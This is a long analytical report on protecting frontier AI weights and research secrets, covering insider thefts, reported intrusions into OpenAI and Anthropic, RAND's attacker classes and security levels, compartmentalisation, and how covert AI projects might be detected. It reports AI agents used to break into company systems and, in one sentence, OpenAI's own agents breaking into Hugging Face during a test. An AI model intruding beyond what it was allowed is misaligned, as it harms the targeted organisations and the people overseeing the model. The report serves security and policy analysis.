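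Ding faced up to ten years on each trade secret count, but his sentence for copying some of the most valuable engineering documents in AI was shorter than the 18 months Levandowski received, though never served, for taking one file from Google's car project. Liew got 15 years for selling DuPont's pigment process, but prosecutors had convinced his jury of a link to the Chinese state, and the conviction survived. This matters for deterrence because an engineer considering a theft today has reason to expect a punishment closer to Ding's than to Liew's, unless a government is visibly involved.

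Ding's lawyers argued that large numbers of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents, and that nobody had shown that he used them commercially. The jury convicted him, but if the claim about access is even partly true, Google had done little to compartmentalise its supercomputer designs. Wide access also makes it harder for a company to show that it took reasonable care.

In another pending case, US prosecutors accuse three engineers of taking secrets from Google and other firms and moving confidential data to places including Iran (US Department of Justice, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). Nothing in the allegations shows that the secrets concerned AI models.

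### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder plugged in behind a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and deals. OpenAI told the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October. Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, had worked at OpenAI since 2025.

Prosecutors say Alfozan planted the recorder about two days before OpenAI found it. According to the criminal complaint, cameras recorded him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room, which the FBI says filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. Security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential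 meetings*.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that he worked for anyone. They have changed what they tell the court about a foreign government. In October they wrote that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They said he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers pointed out that he was applying to become an American citizen.

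In November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, one prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings, and had found trade secret material on his computer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports both statements. Both can be true, because an engineer may have such material on a computer without having stolen it, but they leave the accusation unclear. The judge said there was "no spy story" before him for now and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

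OpenAI said it had no sign of Alfozan improperly accessing or removing model weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. A recorder is poorly suited to stealing any of those, but it works well for learning plans and might catch an insight short enough to explain in two sentences. If the prosecutors are right that dozens of meetings were recorded, some of the recordings were probably made earlier or in other rooms, since the device was in place for only two days.

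In both cases, officials have publicly claimed more than the evidence so far supports. The FBI's director said that the OpenAI recorder was meant to capture discussions of superintelligence technology, and the director of national intelligence spoke of national security implications. Evidence of a state's involvement may yet appear, but for now the two best-known insider cases at American AI companies are a proven theft for private gain and an accusation of eavesdropping with an uncertain motive.

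### Three intrusions and two accounts of each

In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about GPT-4, then its most capable model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, which would mean that every employee had access to the stolen details. OpenAI did not announce the breach, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024.

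Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, had written an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about how easily China could study the company's technology. He shared it with some board members after the 2023 breach. A Reuters investigation of OpenAI's security, carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, cites three people familiar with the memo. Nobody has publicly linked the hacker to China.

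The other two intrusions were by security researchers who reported themselves. In July 2026, three people from Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model, Claude, to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there into some internal systems. An older version of Claude had failed at the task, but Anthropic released a stronger one that evening, and the researchers had a way in by the next day, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*.

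The researchers reached OpenAI's main code repository, a shared store of software where they could read files and suggest changes. People familiar with the repository told reporters that it holds many of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but is not thought to hold model weights. The researchers say they suggested a harmless edit to a documentation file as proof of their access, then stopped once they saw how sensitive the repository was. OpenAI says that its review found only "limited reads" of information about private repositories and code changes, and that it has fixed the problems.

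OpenAI described what the researchers read, but the researchers' own account of what they could have read is the better measure of security, because a spy would not have stopped where they did.

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. After its staff had tried for several days without success, its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages, including some in which employees discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

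Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and had seen contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

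Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed normal industry practice by keeping its access to data to a minimum. Both companies had an interest in how the findings were received. Cathedral gains from alarm because three federal agencies had recently hired it for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. According to Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, he thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software suppliers better.

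An unnamed senior American official worried that if a new start-up could do this, Chinese hackers soon could too. The comparison is partly fair, because an intelligence service has more people and more time, and nobody pays it to report what it finds. But Cathedral got into the systems that Anthropic uses for sales and hiring, which is weak evidence of how hard it would be to reach the servers that hold the model weights.

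Two of these three intrusions involved Slack messages. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that a developer who quit Anthropic in September had already complained publicly that the company relied on ordinary chat services to discuss critical work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had described this weakness in general terms.

### Weights that did get out

According to the companies, none of the incidents described so far involved the loss of model weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model made by Mistral, a French AI company, appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

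In both cases the company had already given the weights to outsiders, and neither model was the most capable of its time, so these leaks are poor evidence of how well a company guards weights it keeps to itself. They do show how quickly a thief or a careless user can spread weights beyond recovery. Once the LLaMA files were on the forum, thousands of people had copies and Meta had no practical way to get them back.

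There is no public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading model from its developer's own servers. This is some evidence that developers have kept their weights secure, but a state could run a stolen model secretly in its own data centres, and the developer might never notice the theft because it would still have its own copy.

### Distillation

A rival that cannot get a model's weights can still train its own model on the first model's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory saying that six China-based AI companies had run large-scale distillation campaigns against the main American models. The targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The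 advisory is an accusation and carries less weight than a court's finding, although the agencies have seen more evidence than the public has.

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that companies that distill a model also try to work out how it reasons. The resulting copy is partial, and the company still needs a capable model of its own to train on the original's answers.

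It is debatable whether distillation counts as the loss of a secret. In July, before the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described it as "stealing". But trade secret law lets customers study what they have bought, in this case the model's answers. The American companies forbid distillation in their terms of use, so a customer who does it is at least breaking a contract.

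People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The argument became heated in July, when Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, a model that was closer to the best American ones than many people in Washington had expected. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American outputs and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. Only Moonshot could find out, by training the model again without the American outputs and comparing the two, and it has little reason to publish the result.

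Computing power is a third possible explanation. Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced American chips, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. In leaked remarks to investors, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said that a shortage of chips was holding Chinese companies back. He wanted 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Liang may have stressed the shortage because he was asking investors for money. Still, if copied answers could replace most of the training, a company in his position would not be so short of chips.

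Distillation probably helps a follower catch up if it already has good engineers and a lot of computing power, and helps much less if it lacks them. Glitz and Meyersson found the same pattern in East German industry. American officials have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to theft, while Chinese companies have an interest in attributing it to talent. No published measurement has yet settled how much each contributed.

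### How the companies guard their work

The Reuters investigation of OpenAI is the best account of daily practice at a leading AI company. Five people familiar with the company said that some staff had been warning about its security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of them had told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily.

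They complained mainly that each employee could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, the one that Hacktron later entered. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly checked its internal tools for security problems, even though researchers often modified the tools.

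The repository was large and tangled, which may once have protected it because a thief would have had trouble finding anything. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, which removes a protection the company never planned and probably never counted among its defences.

OpenAI disputes some of this. It says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and spends heavily on security. It also says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, that the main repository does not contain its model weights or all of its code, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work. Some of the complaints may therefore apply more to the OpenAI of 2023 than to that of late 2026, though Hacktron's entry in July suggests that at least some of the problem lasted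 until then.

In July, Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems, and news came out that OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. The NSA also made its big changes after an embarrassment, the Snowden leaks.

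The companies are also hiring from government and adopting its security practices. According to a Financial Times report described in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta's most advanced AI laboratory has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

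Anthropic has also had to describe the threat to investors. In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of share sales, the company says it has been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more of them. It adds that state-backed actors and competitors may put pressure on employees after they join. A government would rarely publish such an admission about its own laboratories. Anthropic doesn't say in the filing how many impostors applied or whether it hired any.

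These measures bring private AI firms' security closer to a defence contractor's without placing them under state secrecy rules. But RAND's five security levels are meant to describe which adversaries a company could stop, and we can't judge that from its turnstiles and former spies alone.

### Speed against security

Former employees mostly attribute the security gaps to competition. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. Several of the staff who had raised concerns came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

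Security slows research. An engineer who needs permission to read code may wait days to learn how a colleague solved a problem, or never learn that the solution exists, when full access would have let them find it in minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept a fairly open internal culture because many AI researchers come from universities, are used to talking freely, and might work elsewhere if they could not.

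A rough calculation shows why a company might choose speed over security. Suppose tighter security slows research by 10 percent, which puts the developer about 1.2 months behind after a year. If a theft would bring a rival six months closer, the security is worth having only if it cuts the chance of a theft that year by at least 20 percentage points, because 20 percent of six months is 1.2 months. A company that thinks the chance is only 10 percent to begin with will not adopt the security, because the chance cannot fall by that much.

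Managers can see what a company loses when security slows it down, but they have to guess what it would lose from a theft. A delayed product shows up in the accounts and a competitor's launch is in the news, while a successful theft may never be discovered. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everybody else. Both errors push a company towards too little security, even if its leaders are careful and patriotic.

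DePue's argument still has limits. Some protections barely slow the work, such as keeping the most valuable training methods off company-wide chat. Putting off protections can also cause disruption later, as OpenAI found when it had to move a quarter of its production engineers at once. A government that believed it was in a race would face the same trade-off between secrecy and speed. Groves faced it when he hired scientists whom his own security officers distrusted, because he needed them to finish the bomb.

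### Thefts that nobody noticed or announced

There have surely been more incidents than we know about. Google missed Ding's copying for a year and a half. We know about Hacktron and Cathedral because they wanted us to know. Anthropic's monitoring caught some of Cathedral's activity, but Anthropic has not said how much went undetected.

Disclosure is uneven as well. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, but in 2026 it disclosed the recorder within about two weeks of finding it. Greater openness can make a company's security look worse even when the security hasn't changed. Companies that sell shares to the public will have to report more, so the number of known incidents may rise even if the number of thefts falls. Nearly all of the record also comes from American companies. We know very little about what has leaked from Chinese companies, so we can't conclude that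 they leak less.

This record is unimpressive compared with what people would want for a technology that one American official likened to nuclear weapons, but we can't tell from it whether a government would have done better. No government is known to run a frontier AI project of its own, so we can't compare OpenAI's or Google's losses with those of a state laboratory that has thousands of AI researchers, a product everyone wants to copy and several foreign intelligence services trying to get in.

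The closest comparison is the NSA's hacking tools, which the Shadow Brokers obtained even though the agency requires security clearances and has dealt with foreign spies for far longer than AI companies have.

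## Expert assessments of what it takes to protect advanced AI

Known thefts show where security failed, but not how much security would have been enough. Researchers have tried to work that out by asking professionals who attack and defend secret systems. The most systematic attempt began with RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which introduced the five security levels now common in discussions of AI.

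### Five classes of attacker

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attacks into five classes by how many skilled people an operation uses, how long it lasts and how large its budget is.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist |
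| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | A criminal gang, an industrial spy or an insider |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | A leading state, in a standard operation |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A leading state, in a top-priority operation |

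The classes describe operations rather than countries, so an intelligence service might run a class 4 operation against one company and save its class 5 effort for another. An insider usually has far less money and skill than a criminal gang, but RAND put both in class 3 because stopping either takes about the same investment.

Next, the researchers listed 38 routes an attacker could use to reach the weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic security. The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which a company would need it. For example, eight routes seemed feasible only for classes 4 and 5, so a company aiming for the third level, SL3, could ignore them. Each of the first four levels should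 probably stop the matching class of attack. There is less assurance for SL5, which only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most class 5 operations.

A score describes a single attempt, so it understates the danger to a company that many groups want to steal from. If ten independent operations each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, break-ins, tampered equipment and the abilities of the strongest states, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that matter most to frontier AI.

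RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against class 5 operations, and that building the missing defences might take about five years. Sella Nevo, who led the study, compared models with cryptographic keys in an interview with AI Frontiers. Decades of experience have shown that a computer can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable evidence for model weights, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A government or a company could avoid this problem by keeping its model on an isolated network, but the company would have to stop selling access over the internet.

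### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

The size of model weights partly protects them from theft. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so RAND recommended physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Copying a 2-terabyte file over a connection that carries 10 million bits a second would take more than 18 days, which would give the company time to notice. A training trick described in 300 characters would cross the same connection in less than a thousandth of a second, and a researcher could also memorize it.

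Companies can also let employees use a model without reading its weights. RAND's benchmark requires weights to be kept on servers and off laptops from the second level up. There is no equivalent rule for a training method, because the people who develop it have to see it, discuss it and write it down.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the approach to algorithmic insights in a July 2026 study. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. Eight participants were listed under security engineering or security leadership, and only one as an expert in AI research.

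The list has 44 routes, 38 of them from the study of model weights. The six new ones are watching a building from outside, bugging it from inside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of people in conversation, learning from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks information.

Most of these methods would be useless for stealing terabytes of data, but they can be enough to steal an idea. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States with a listening device inside, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. The recorder behind the television at OpenAI was a cruder device for the same purpose.

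AI also creates new ways for secrets to leak. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it.

The experts named human intelligence gathering as their top concern. This includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and training an agent to get hired, as well as collecting what employees say carelessly at a conference dinner. A skilled spy can steer a friendly conversation so that the other person never realises what they have given away. AI researchers are used to talking freely and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

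The experts judged several routes feasible even for a class 1 attacker with about $1,000, including exposed passwords and former employees. Each rating covers a single step and a real theft usually requires several, so such an attacker could not necessarily steal OpenAI's best ideas. Still, the ratings mean that expensive defences against foreign states are of little use to a company that neglects basic security.

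The ratings are hard to check because the appendix to which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers for the full scores does not contain them.

### Dividing the secret

The main defence for insights is compartmentalisation. Suppose a developer divides its methods among five teams, and an intelligence service has a 20 percent chance of getting into each. If those chances are independent, the service has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one team's methods but only about a 0.03 percent chance of getting all five.

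Teams in separate compartments may share a security office or an equipment supplier, so one weakness could expose several of them. A thief may also need to breach only one compartment if it holds the most valuable idea. Compartmentalisation therefore protects a large collection of methods much better than it protects a single breakthrough.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. At a company with no compartmentalisation, she messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

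At level 2, an employee who wants another team's recipe has to ask her manager, who asks the head of that team. The head sends a summary instead of the recipe. This depends on good habits, since no software stops anyone from sharing more.

Level 3 makes the arrangement formal by giving each team's secrets a codeword and a separate confidentiality agreement. Someone on the other team writes a summary that omits the recipe's techniques. The company's software records the transfer and raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged material. An insider who tried to collect secrets from many teams would leave a record of such requests.

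By level 4, two people must approve the transfer. Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her if it leaks, and each team's files have separate encryption keys. She leaves her phone outside the secure offices, which have no Wi-Fi, and the company may search her bag on her way out. She needs approval for foreign trips and must tell the company about relationships that someone could use to pressure her. She also can't use an AI coding assistant that runs on another company's servers, though a frontier developer could give her its own.

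At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe and cannot contact them, so she sends her question through an administrator. Two researchers write an answer in a secure building, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. Neither team can work from home, and the company may require them to live on site.

Nobody has measured how much this would slow research. Getting an answer to one question might take days instead of minutes, but the questions nobody asks may slow research more. A researcher who doesn't know that a technique exists can't suggest a better use for it, just as outsiders could not help GCHQ find uses for its cipher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that separating people completely is especially hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

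### The dispute over cost

The workshop participants agreed about basic security but not about the strictest measures. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence world thought such measures were essential against foreign states. Each group's work may have shaped its view, since intelligence officers have seen attacks that never became public and corporate security staff have to justify their budgets.

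Hardly anyone disputed that high security would be expensive. People disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that much, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately left this for each company to decide.

Dean Ball's warning that engineers would rather join a start-up than move to a remote site depends on high security affecting a large share of the staff. Nevo told AI Frontiers that this was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Most people at an AI company never need to read the weights of its best model, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. He also thought a national AI project would need SL5 only if stopping a top-priority operation by a foreign state was critical.

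Nevo's reply is convincing for weights but much less so for insights. The 2026 study, which he co-wrote, concludes that protecting insights would interfere more with productivity, because it requires restricting people, conversations and documents throughout the working day. Ball's objection therefore applies to a company that wants to keep its methods secret from a leading state.

A company could compromise by protecting its model weights and its research insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This would let the company keep most of its open culture and still make its finished models hard to steal. But a foreign state could use the less protected insights to learn how to build the next model, and could build it if it had enough chips and engineers.

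### Vetting a workforce from many countries

At the strictest level of security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow only people cleared under one country's system to access the most sensitive insights, and would not routinely share them with foreign employees. Because many of the top AI researchers come from China, an American project that followed this rule would lose some of them and wait a long time for others to be cleared.

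The problem is somewhat smaller than the share of Chinese-born researchers suggests. That share is based on where people first studied, and some of them have since become American citizens, who can apply for clearance. But investigators may struggle to check someone's early life in a country that will not cooperate.

Excluding foreigners would also be a crude way to keep out spies. Of the three well-known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Hall and Greenglass were born in New York. Fuchs was born in Germany, but so were other refugees whose work the Manhattan Project badly needed. A project can monitor how all its staff handle secrets, regardless of where they were born, and the NSA adopted that approach after Snowden.

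### Gladstone AI's warning

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies AI and national security, reached much more alarming conclusions in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They examined how the United States could run a national project to build AI far more capable than people. They spent a year on the research and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces soldiers and builders of data centres.

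They wrote that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had sources inside them. Insiders had told them during an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If that is true, the industry's most serious thefts are missing from the public record.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because most of the sources are anonymous and part of the published text is blacked out. One researcher described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", which closely resembles the title of Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI, so similar stories may come from the same few people. "Penetrated" is also a loose word, since one junior employee who reports to Beijing would make it true.

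Still, the milder claim seems likely. These companies have thousands of employees and products that every major intelligence service wants to understand, so it would be surprising if none of those services had a source at any of the companies. The claim that states regularly steal the weights needs stronger evidence than the word of unnamed insiders, because copying weights leaves more traces than talking to an employee.

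Harris and Harris also explain why a government project would not automatically be safer. American data centres depend on components made in China, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. A project that used the existing equipment could bring a foreign state's backdoors into its own secure building. Replacing those suppliers would take years. If the government also took over a company's staff and software, it would inherit any spies and tampered code.

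A former OpenAI researcher gave a different explanation for weak security. He thought the company's leaders understood the danger but expected no serious punishment for a theft, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind competitors. He admitted this was a guess. If he is right, better information about foreign spies would change little unless governments or investors also penalized poor security.

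### Which level the companies have reached

No independent body appears to have published a security grade for any leading AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the first two security levels for insights as largely an extension of ordinary business security, and guess that many AI developers already have most of it in place. They consider level 3 achievable because defence contractors already work in a similar way.

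That guess seems generous for level 2, which requires a company to share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. OpenAI's company-wide chat channels and shared code repository did not meet that requirement, though the company has since restricted access to its most sensitive work. A fair guess for late 2026 is that leading companies meet level 2 in many respects and level 3 in some, with gaps that outsiders cannot see. A single neglected system can undo much of this protection, since attackers look for the weakest one.

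Planning for the top level has started, but nobody has announced a finished system. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of AI companies, national security officials, chip suppliers and security researchers, has more than 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its first standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare.

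The June 2026 edition from the SL5 Task Force has 43 requirements, intended to provide protection against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. The group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to work under such rules all the time.

This plan depends on hardware that may not be ready. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* explains that commercial AI chips still fall short of the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the equipment. The task force's *Open Questions* adds that if developers of very large projects cannot secure the network links between sites, they may have to carry data between them on physical storage, which would make it hard or impossible to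 train one model across several locations.

Government agencies are also working on less demanding standards. In July 2026 Guo and Tomlinson published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft for NIST, the American standards agency. The draft analyses the threats to AI data centres and proposes basic protections, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda of a NIST workshop that month included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on SL5 (NIST, 2026).

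General standards for data centres leave important gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the flow of data in AI computing. Shutting down a cluster to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time, so operators have a reason to ignore doubtful warnings.

### Whether the top level requires a government

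Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that companies might need government help to reach the two highest security levels. They mention background checks to government standards and secure buildings that officials may have to approve. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further, arguing that only the government has the authority and abilities SL5 requires and that companies have too little incentive to pay for it.

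A rich company can build an isolated data centre and hire guards on its own, but it cannot grant security clearances, tap a suspected spy's telephone or read intelligence reports about whom a foreign service is trying to recruit. A government can provide all of this help to a private company, as it already does for companies that build classified aircraft. SL5 therefore probably requires the state's cooperation, but not state ownership.

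No one has shown that a government system holding frontier AI would reach SL5 either. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies, along with Google and Microsoft, among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Governments have protected some small, isolated systems for decades, but a frontier model needs a huge data centre, constant software changes and many skilled people who understand it.

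Testing a claim of SL5 directly would be very difficult, because 1,000 specialists would have to attack the system for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Smaller tests can find weaknesses, as Hacktron and Cathedral did, but a small team's failure to break in is little evidence of what a large state could do. Both RAND studies therefore rely on expert judgement about whether a set of defences would hold.

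AI is also making those judgements outdated. RAND classifies attacks largely by the human labour behind them, and AI agents are replacing some of that labour, as they did in Cathedral's test of Anthropic. If agents let ten people do the work of 100, a criminal gang could mount what is now a class 4 operation, and a company with defences built for class 3 would no longer be safe from the gang. Defenders can use the same agents to find weaknesses first, but this doesn't protect ideas that employees remember.

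## Whether an advanced AI project could be hidden

A covert project is one whose existence or scale its developer hides from rivals or regulators. RAND's security levels describe how to protect a project's weights and methods, but those protections don't hide the building. A rival that learns the project exists can speed up its own work or plan sabotage without stealing anything.

Hiding a project is separate from hiding what its models can do. OpenAI is known to train models, but few people outside the company know how good its best unreleased one is. Most research on detection is about projects rather than their models' abilities, and it comes from people who want international limits on AI and need to know whether a country could cheat.

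### Chips

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. These companies, and the governments that regulate them, can see much of the advanced hardware that anyone buys.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use counts by the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many chips could escape notice. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and the others to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million. xAI's Colossus, a huge data centre, has room for 200,000. A million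 is an upper limit, because a hidden project could use all of those chips only if one organisation had collected them.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites.

Official sales records also miss smuggling. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling to China had probably been large enough to seriously undermine American export limits. A buyer with an ordinary reason to want fast computers, such as a trading firm, may not need to smuggle. By mid-2022 the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer reportedly owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the best AI chips in the world, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's sales records would not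 have shown that the fund was going to start an AI laboratory, DeepSeek, a year later.

A state can buy chips through contractors or take them from companies it controls. A firm can rent computing power instead of buying chips, but then the provider knows about the rental.

Trying out ideas takes far less hardware than training a leading model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But people in the industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so leading the field eventually requires a lot of chips.

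### Electricity

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. The electricity company and anyone with access to its records can see this pattern. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and ordinary data centres have much the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

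Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, the same amount that 5,500 American homes use. They consider this too little to reveal a secret site. The computation chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so if that continues, the same computation will need about a tenth of the power in five years.

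A state has more ways than a private firm to hide its electricity demand, because it can order a utility to keep quiet or put the computers on a military base that has its own power supply. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts, though not easily. A private firm usually has to ask a utility for a connection. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite picture of Colossus with a planned 150 MW substation marked on it.

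### Buildings and cooling

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what an analyst can learn from commercial satellite images of data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW. The main halls are large, with flat, often white roofs. Backup generators stand beside them in neat rows, and cooling towers have big circular fans on top.

Pictures worked well for checking companies' claims about construction. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, estimates based on the visible cooling equipment gave a capacity of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. That range is wide, and the pictures cannot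 show which chips are inside or what they are used for.

Smaller sites are much harder to recognise because the outward signs are weaker, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The last row of the table extends their power figures to the scale the federation studied.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
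| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
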